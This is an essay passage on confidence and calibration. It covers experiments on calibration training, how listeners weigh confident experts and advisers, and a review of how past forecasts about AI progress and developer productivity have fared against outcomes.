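Telling people whether each answer was right often fails to make them better calibrated. They seem to need a comparison between their stated probabilities and their record. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people this comparison after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. Their calibration improved, but nearly all of the improvement followed the first round of feedback, and it didn't carry over to questions with different content. Koriat and colleagues inferred that people had learned to make a simple adjustment to the numbers they gave.

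The training in Tetlock and Mellers's tournament was shorter and had broader effects. Forecasters spent less than an hour learning, among other things, to start from base rates and to average several estimates. In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported that over four years the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with forecasters who had none. Moore and colleagues found that it also reduced overconfidence. The forecasters then practised with scored questions for months, which may be why the effects lasted.

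An AI system's stated probabilities may also teach people caution. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a preprint from November, describes an experiment in which 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells, learning the right answer after each, and then another 100, seeing an AI system's prediction after each. Finally, they took a test without help.

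The system was right about 94% of the time, and the researchers showed its predictions in three ways. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for a system that accurate. A second group saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and therefore mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

| What the AI system displayed | Change in calibration error | Change in accuracy |
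|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | .063 to .041 | +3.8 points |
| Well-calibrated probabilities | No clear change | +3.0 points |
| Category only | No clear change | +2.6 points |

Only the cautious display improved people's calibration. In the study's model of the average participant, novices in this group who were 90% sure were right about 65% of the time before seeing the system's predictions and about 77% of the time afterwards. They were still clearly overconfident, but the gap between their confidence and their accuracy had roughly halved.

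They had not learned which cells were difficult. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in all three groups, and discrimination improved no more with the cautious display than with the others. The novices seem to have copied the system's general level of caution. This helped because they began far too confident, and the same display might harm a learner who was already too cautious. The final test took place in the same session and covered only blood cells, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts or applies to other material.

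### Kahneman's army interview

Another way to close the gap, besides lowering people's confidence, is to make their judgments more accurate. Kahneman tried this in the mid-1950s, soon after his experience with the leaderless group exercise, when the Israeli army asked him to redesign its interview for all combat recruits. Interviewers had been talking to each recruit for 15 to 20 minutes and forming a general impression of how well he would do, but the army had found these impressions almost useless.

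Kahneman, who had been reading Meehl, chose six traits that seemed relevant, including responsibility and sociability. For each, he wrote factual questions about the recruit's past, such as how many jobs he had held and how punctual he had been. Interviewers had to score each trait from 1 to 5 before moving on to the next, so that a good impression on one wouldn't influence the other scores. A formula would then combine the six scores. The interviewers were furious, and one complained that Kahneman was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he told them to score all six traits, then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier, and give him an overall score.

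Several months later the army compared the scores of several hundred recruits with their commanders' assessments. The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old interviews had. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman described the improvement as going from "completely useless" to "moderately useful". He gave no correlation, but modern estimates of .19 for unstructured interviews and .42 for structured ones suggest how large such an improvement can be.

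To Kahneman's surprise, the score interviewers gave with their eyes closed was about as accurate as the sum of their six trait scores. Their intuition had become useful once they had gathered the right facts and scored them separately. The army measured only the accuracy of the scores, so nobody knows whether the new interviewers felt less certain than the old ones.

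## How audiences respond to confident experts

The Israeli army could compare its interviewers' scores with how the recruits later performed. Most people who listen to an expert have no record of how accurate that expert's past judgments were, but they still have to decide how much it should count that the expert sounds sure.

### What certainty is worth as evidence

Suppose a listener thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and then hears an expert say she is certain of it. Suppose also that this expert sounds certain 80% of the time, whether she is right or wrong. Of 100 such claims, 30 are true and 70 are false, so she will sound certain about 24 true ones and 56 false ones. Since 24 is 30% of those 80 claims, the listener should stay at 30%.

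If an expert makes 100 claims, of which 30 are true, and sounds certain about 80% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones, she will sound certain about 24 true claims and 28 false ones. When she sounds certain, a listener should therefore raise the probability that her claim is true from 30% to 24 ÷ 52, or about 46%. Her certainty is useful evidence, but the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

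The general rule is

odds after hearing certainty = odds before × (how often she is certain when right ÷ how often she is certain when wrong)

A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. The second expert is twice as likely to sound certain when she is right as when she is wrong, so hearing her sound certain doubles the odds to 6 to 7, or a 46% chance. An expert who sounds certain only 20% of the time when right and 10% when wrong would, when certain, move the listener just as far. If the second expert doesn't sound certain, the chance that the claim is true falls to 12.5%.

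We can apply the rule to the clinician whose confidence correlated .15 with her accuracy. She felt sure about 77 of her 140 correct diagnoses (55%) and 23 of her 60 wrong ones (38%). She was therefore about 1.4 times as likely to feel sure when she was right as when she was wrong, so her confidence would raise a listener's estimate that she was right from 30% to only 38%.

Listeners seldom know these frequencies, and an expert who gains from being believed can change them. If the second expert starts to sound certain in 70% of the cases where she is wrong, her certainty will raise the listener's estimate only from 30% to 33%. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* similarly argues that trusting confident people may be justified when they share the listener's goals, as members of a hiring committee do, but is risky when they are selling something.

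When people work together, their confidence can be a good clue to how strong their evidence is. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* describes experiments with pairs of people in which one could have stronger evidence than the other. Those with strong evidence suggested an answer first almost three times as often as those with weak evidence. However, speaking first made people more persuasive whether their evidence was strong or weak.

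### Two financial advisers

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the chances that various stocks would rise. As Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) explain in *Cheap talk and credibility*, the two advisers always agreed on whether a stock would rise or fall, and both were right about 18 of the 24 stocks. But one was more confident by 15 percentage points, so if the moderate adviser gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the extreme adviser gave it 80%.

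The students tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments. Two-thirds said they would rather hire him, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). They also thought he knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence led them to believe he had made more correct calls. But he added the 15 points whether he was right or wrong, so the points didn't help the students tell which calls were correct.

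The students may have had another reason to prefer the extreme adviser. If the moderate adviser had said 75% every time and the extreme one 90%, the extreme adviser would have been closer to the outcome on 18 stocks and further away on only six. The average gap between his forecasts and the outcomes would have been 0.30, compared with 0.38 for the moderate adviser, though his Brier score would have been worse (0.21 compared with 0.19). A student who watched one stock at a time could easily have concluded that the extreme adviser was the better forecaster.

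Thoughtful listeners can still be swayed by overconfidence. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students who enjoyed thinking hard were, if anything, more likely to prefer the extreme adviser. But Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation was very certain.

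### Mistakes by confident witnesses

Confidence can backfire when listeners catch a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with invented court cases in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes the work in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first experiment, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted uncertainty, and in half the versions was wrong by an hour and a half about when the thief left.

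In one experiment, students found a confident witness more credible than an uncertain one when the testimony contained no mistake, but less credible when it did. In a second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. They believed the confident witness more at first, but believed the uncertain one more after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

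The rule for weighing certainty explains why this can be sensible. Suppose a juror thinks a witness is equally likely to be careful or a blusterer. Careful witnesses sound certain 80% of the time when they are right and 10% of the time when they are wrong, while blusterers sound certain 80% of the time either way. The last column of the table shows how far the witness's certainty about a new claim should move the juror's estimate that the claim is true, starting from 30%.

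| What the juror has seen | Chance that the witness is careful | Chance that the new claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes yet | 50% | 43% |
| A mistake the witness was certain about | 11% | 32% |
| A mistake the witness was unsure about | 82% | 60% |

A mistake may also be a sign of poor memory, which would lower the last two figures. Even so, if someone admits doubt and turns out to be wrong, listeners have a reason to take her more seriously when she is certain.

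Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun concluded from two further experiments in 2008 that people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they see how well a particular person's confidence matches their accuracy. In these experiments, as in the earlier ones, the mistakes were clear and participants had little else to attend to.

### When checking an adviser costs something

Sah and colleagues tested what happens when mistakes are harder to discover. In their first experiment, 184 people, mostly students, estimated people's weights from photographs showing only their heads and shoulders. More accurate answers gave participants a better chance of winning $100. After each estimate, a fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-length picture, named a ten-pound range and said how sure he was. Participants could then revise their estimate before learning the correct weight.

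Each adviser was either about 95% sure or about 30% sure, and was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all five. Participants later rated how credible their adviser was.

| Adviser | Right five times | Wrong five times |
|---|---|---|
| About 95% sure | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| About 30% sure | 3.67 | 2.84 |

As in the courtroom experiments, confidence made a mistaken adviser less credible, but it didn't significantly affect how closely people followed the advice. On average, they moved 84% of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's when he was accurate and 54% when he was not.

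The second experiment divided 377 people into three groups. After each photograph, one group learned for free how accurate the adviser was. Another group never learned, and the third could pay to find out.

| Information about accuracy | Moved toward a confident adviser | Moved toward an unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| Available for a price | 77% | 54% |

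The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. When people could not see how accurate the adviser was, they followed confident advice more closely. Those who never found out how accurate the adviser was followed bad advice as closely as good advice.

Among people who could pay for information to check their adviser, 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought it, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. This is worrying because people follow a confident adviser more closely, so his mistakes do more harm. People who never paid moved 83% of the way toward the advice when the adviser was confident and 42% when he was unsure. Confidence made no difference among those who paid at least once, although people who choose to check may already be less impressed by confidence.

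These people were not necessarily foolish. The information cost one lottery ticket per photograph, and nobody could win more than two. Without it, they knew only how sure the adviser was and that he had seen a better picture. Following a confident adviser would have been reasonable if most advisers were well calibrated, but in this experiment confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident adviser even after seeing the results. The students apparently had no money at stake and made no predictions of their own. The gap in confidence was also only 15 points, compared with about 65 in the weight experiments, so they may not have noticed the overconfidence.

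People can know an adviser's record and still use it poorly. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) asked 89 people to judge which way dots were moving on a screen, with advice from seven artificial advisers in turn. One adviser's confidence correlated with its accuracy at about .7, while another's had almost no correlation. People relied more on better advisers, but they were much less accurate than they could have been with the same information, mainly because they gave too much weight to their own judgments and confidence. They also often failed to apply what they knew about an adviser to a particular piece of advice, even when the researchers had described that adviser to them in advance.

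### How confident experts become well known

Advisers may exaggerate their confidence because they expect to benefit. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite some support for this expectation, including a 2011 study by Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore in which people were more likely to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, 120 people acted as advisers. They saw the evidence as a grid of black and white squares, so the researchers could tell when they overstated its strength. On average, the advisers overstated it, and by more when the client was ignoring them.

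The best-known experts can be surer than their colleagues even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 experts on a country are certain of their forecasts, and a television producer is four times as likely to invite any one of them as any one of the others. Half of the guests will then be certain, compared with a fifth of all the experts. A viewer who assumes the guests are typical will think that experts as a group know far more about the country's future than they claim to.

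This kind of selection makes the guests less accurate only if the surest experts are less accurate than the rest. Tetlock found that they often were, and that the experts in his study the news media consulted most were more overconfident and made worse forecasts than their obscure colleagues. He thought hedgehogs appealed to the media because they told simple, definite stories. The finding is a correlation, so fame may also have made experts overconfident, for example by giving them a public position to defend.

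Bold forecasters can also become famous through luck. Suppose 10 of 100 economists predict a crash every year, and a crash happens one year in ten. When it comes, only those ten have predicted it, so a reporter looking for someone who saw it coming has to interview one of them. In 2010 Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found evidence of this in a Wall Street Journal survey of economic forecasters, where those who had most often been right about extreme outcomes tended to have worse records overall.

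A 2013 study by Ben Smith and Jadrian Wooten found that, among people who predicted sports results on Twitter, sounding confident was associated with a larger gain in followers than being right. This supports the idea that audiences reward confidence. Unlike Tetlock's research, however, the study did not compare famous and obscure experts on the same political questions.

### Admitting uncertainty

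Experts who believe that expressing doubt will reduce the public's trust in them may be too pessimistic. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes four online experiments, with 4,249 people, on how readers respond when they are told that a figure is uncertain. In the first experiment, some people read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also read that the number could be between 1,413,000 and 1,555,000, or that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

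Across four experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, giving a numerical range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it (0.03). Admitting uncertainty in words reduced trust more, by 0.55 standard deviations for the number and 0.21 for its source. The researchers suggest that a range is precise enough that people don't take the admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence.

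In the third experiment, an article said that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a very wide range, from 17,000 to 215,000. Readers who saw the range trusted the number and the civil servants responsible for it about as much as readers who didn't. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust either, but it also didn't make readers think the number was less certain. The fourth experiment used figures on migration, a more divisive subject, and people's views on immigration didn't affect how they responded to the uncertainty.

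Van der Bles and colleagues ran a test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Some saw that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and others saw the same figure with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range thought the figure less certain, but their trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist was not significantly lower. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern among 10,519 people who read Covid-19 statistics. A range may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

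Averages can hide differences between readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* summarises earlier research on environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

These experiments concerned official statistics about the past or present, and no one offered a more definite rival figure. A forecaster might keep her audience's trust but still lose its attention to someone who sounds surer. Gaertig and Simmons tested this more directly in 2018, in 11 studies where 4,806 people used advice to predict uncertain events. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but giving a probability or a range did not lower their opinion of an adviser. When choosing between an adviser who gave certain advice and one who gave uncertain advice,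 they more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice.

This is compatible with what Price and Stone found. Their students preferred an adviser who said 80% to one who said 65%, but neither adviser claimed certainty. A forecaster who says "65%" may therefore lose clients to one who says "80%", but she probably won't lose them just for giving a probability.

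## Confident forecasts about AI that can be checked

Most public forecasts about AI don't include a probability, but many name a date, and enough of those dates have passed to check some of the forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Machines clearly couldn't do that in 1985. He and Allen Newell had earlier predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty.

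Other forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat the best humans at the board game Go, but it took 19 years.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. In 2025 the writer Deena Mousa reported that American radiology programmes were offering a record 1,208 training places and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. AI systems did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but reading scans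 is only part of a radiologist's job.

People remember these forecasts because they failed badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often confident forecasts about AI fail. That requires a set of forecasts chosen without regard to whether they came true.

### Ninety-five predicted dates

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when AI would match human intelligence. Over a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like those still open. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's.

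If forecasters always say "about twenty years", their forecasts contain no information about the date. Rain forecaster A, who said 50% every evening, was just as uninformative but was calibrated. People who say "twenty years" every year will be right only in the year that falls twenty years before the event.

The comparison between experts and others turned out to be a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, pointed out that the public dataset didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person made their prediction, and they acknowledged the error. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters itself, it found researchers working specifically on human-level AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did.

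The sample also consists mostly of people who chose to publish a date, and people who expect AI soon have more reason to do that. AI Impacts found that dates from surveys were roughly a decade later than those in public statements. Armstrong and Sotala had to reduce each prediction to a single year, so their data don't show how sure each forecaster was.

Surveys avoid some of these problems, but their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The same researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues say the later date also requires economic deployment, but respondents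 were told to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt. A machine that is better and cheaper at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view, which is hidden when only one of the dates is quoted.

### Forecasts that were too low

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest with cash prizes for predicting AI systems' scores on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best system at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. On 30 June 2022, Google announced a system that scored 50.3%.

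The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They expected a top score of 57.1%, and the best system scored 67.5%. But they overestimated progress in making image recognition resistant to deliberate tampering. Steinhardt, a specialist, said he had expected slower progress than the forecasters did, so a specialist would not necessarily have done better.

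Forecasts from sophisticated models can also be too slow. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a long analysis of when AI developers would have enough computing power to build AI that could transform the economy. According to a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second. Cotra had said she was least certain of this number, but readers who remembered only the final date would not have known how much the date depended on it.

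Forecasts for a single year can fail within weeks. In mid-January, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicted what AI would be able to do that year. By early March, its prediction for the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked clearly too cautious.

### The existential-risk tournament

The largest test of AI forecasts by people with known credentials began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, they made forecasts about AI progress, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' views closer. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

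By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to four AI results that happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
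| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The four errors aren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models raised all four results. Someone who underestimated that improvement would probably be wrong on all four.

The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. On all of these questions the experts expected more change than the superforecasters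 did, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than the rule that trends would continue.

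The institute had hoped to use the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts to judge whose views on extinction to trust. But the correlations between that accuracy and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero, so neither those who were worried about extinction nor those who weren't can claim to have been the better forecasters.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, and many of these had nothing to do with AI. Random error in a score shrinks any correlation with it:

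observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

If skill accounted for a quarter of the variation, a true correlation of .30 would show up as .15, which could easily go undetected in a study of fewer than 170 people. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

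### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Besides forecasting how AI systems will do on benchmarks, people make confident judgments about how much AI is helping them. METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems' abilities, tested some of these judgments in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide, for each task, whether they could use AI tools.

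Suppose a task took 100 minutes without AI. On average, the programmers' forecasts, their later impressions and the measured result correspond to these times:

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the study | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

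AI made the programmers slower, but they finished the study believing it had made them faster. They couldn't easily notice the mistake, because each task was different and they did it only once, either with AI or without it. They never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Employers have the same problem when they never see how rejected applicants would have performed.

The outside experts had detailed information about the study and a financial incentive to be accurate. They could earn up to $50 under a formula that, like the Brier score, penalised the square of their error in forecasting the ratio of time without AI to time with it. The true ratio was 0.84. The economists' forecast implied 1.64, which would have earned about $18.

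The trial had 16 programmers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also stressed that the participants knew these large projects unusually well, so AI could help them less. The trial shows that people misjudged an effect they had experienced, but it doesn't show how certain they were, because nobody stated a probability.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools from August 2025, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original programmers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more).

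Withholding tasks like this can hide a large effect. If all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for 40% of them but doesn't affect the rest, it saves 20% of the total time. If programmers submit only tasks from the other 60%, an experiment will find no saving. METR therefore thinks that AI probably speeds programmers up by more than its raw figures show, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates the overall speed-up in the sample at 6%, still well below what the programmers reported.

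Some of the gap between feeling and measurement may reflect a real benefit other than speed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked how much more value they created with AI, because AI can lead people to take on different work. A researcher might use it to build a chart that she would never have spent a week making by hand. The chart is worth something to her, but much less than a week of her work.

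Evidence that AI was speeding up technical work had grown stronger by late 2026. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two AI models that METR assigned at random. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't withhold tasks from the study. But the pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

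That autumn METR also examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated their answers as very weak evidence, partly because they had put little effort into them.

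The two figures are compatible, because making one person faster doesn't speed up everything else. If half of the work behind a new model went 12 times as fast and the other half didn't change, the whole would go 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12), or about 1.8 times as fast. The employees could therefore have reported their figure honestly, and it could even be correct for some tasks but very misleading about the company as a whole.

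This time, some outside experts had guessed too low. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. The new estimate also has weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it, and the benchmarks behind the estimate cover tasks that are easy to grade.

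### AI 2027

In April 2025 a small group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own development and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. It attracted wide attention, partly because the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a good forecasting record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, recalls a 2021 post in which he described the next five years of AI and got most of it right. In two of the misses it mentions, he expected AI to beat people at the game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports in 2024, but both happened in 2022. That record is evidence of skill, but people noticed it only after the outcomes were known, so some of it may be luck.

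The story's detail makes it easy to check and unlikely to come true in full. Eli Lifland, another co-author, said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific story is valuable even if it is improbable. A reader who finds *AI 2027* convincing because each month leads naturally to the next is responding to its coherence, as the forecasters in Istanbul did when an invasion of Poland made a diplomatic break seem more likely.

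In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the story's descriptive predictions for 2025 to be on track.

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
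| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The programming score started at 72%, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted amount.

The grade depends on the graders' choices. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, but 7 of the 15 concerned computing power, so they averaged over categories and reported the lower figure. Progress in the length of programming tasks that AI could complete was slightly ahead of a central path from their original model, but only 66% as fast as the path on their published graph, which contained an error.

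*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) regraded the story in the summer and put progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. This grade isn't directly comparable with the earlier one because the update removed older predictions, including the missed programming score and some about computing power that had been mostly on track. It calls the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss" because China had not merged its AI projects as the story described. The forecasters' largest error concerned how much the public cares about AI, and they wondered whether they had picked a bad measure of it. They may be right, but forecasters find it easier to see faults in a measure after they have failed on it. The result would be more convincing if it came from independent graders using rules fixed in advance.

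The most detailed outside criticism concerns the model behind the dates. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined how the authors projected the length of task that AI can complete. They gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for all future doublings is

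4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length in under four years, wherever it starts. When someone changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for AI that outperforms the best programmers was still mid-2026, and its median moved only to 2035. The model also included no uncertainty about the starting point or the 10%, which made its range of dates too narrow.

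Lifland checked the critique for factual errors, agreed with parts of it and changed the model. He had already allowed for mistakes he couldn't identify, so his own median for this milestone was 2030, while the model's was December 2028. He now thinks the later date looks better. The model's flaws mean that its precise-looking output was no reason for extra confidence. They don't show that AI will progress slowly, since a flawed model can still produce a correct forecast.

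The forecasters have also changed their minds in both directions. Their dates moved later during 2025. Then in early 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. People who respond to evidence do revise their forecasts, but when a median moves by more than a year in three months, the evidence can't support much confidence in any particular year.

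AI Futures Project's newer model relies partly on programmers' own estimates of how much faster AI makes them. This is risky because programmers in METR's trial thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, when they were really 0.84 times as fast. AI Futures Project has said that it overestimated the benefit of AI in early 2025 because METR had not yet published these results. Anthropic's staff later reported in surveys that their speed-up had grown from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. If they exaggerated in the same proportion as METR's programmers, the true figure would be about 2.7. Kokotajlo discounts the reported 4 even more, to 2.

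### Remarks that nobody can score

Many confident statements about AI can't be checked because nobody can say what would count as being wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* tries to grade various people's predictions for that year. One AI researcher gave a 60% chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve one of mathematics' million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. None did, so his squared error was 0.36. One miss doesn't show that he was overconfident, but his forecast can be recorded alongside other forecasts. Elon Musk said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025. The grader marked this "mostly false" but found it hard to judge, because AI was better than people at some things and much worse at others.

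Sceptics make vague forecasts too. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, written to disagree with *AI 2027*, predicts that nothing particularly scary will happen by the end of 2027. Two readers could easily disagree about whether that has come true. The claim that AI is "aligned", meaning that it reliably does what its makers intend, has a similar problem. Another reader of the *AI 2027* grading observed that nobody can check that claim until something goes wrong.

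Even when forecasts are clear yes-or-no claims, we can't tell whether a forecaster is overconfident unless they say how likely each one is. State of AI Report's *Predictions* lists 69 forecasts from an investor's annual review of the field, which by its own grading had 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A hit rate of 48% would show overconfidence in someone who was sure of every forecast, but not in someone who gave each a 20% chance.

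Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure calibration. The record so far consists of a few contests and surveys, mostly about benchmarks. Forecasters in these have underestimated progress more often than they overestimated it, but there are clear exceptions, sometimes in the same survey. In one survey about 2025, respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best system got 81%. In the same survey, they underestimated the revenue of AI companies, which earned about twice as much as respondents expected.

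### From benchmarks to the long run

Someone who forecasts next year's benchmark scores well may have no special insight into how AI will affect the world. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected AI to match humans before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores. But Epoch points out that a person can expect scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of how soon AI will match people at real work. A year of fast progress on benchmarks would not show that this view is wrong.

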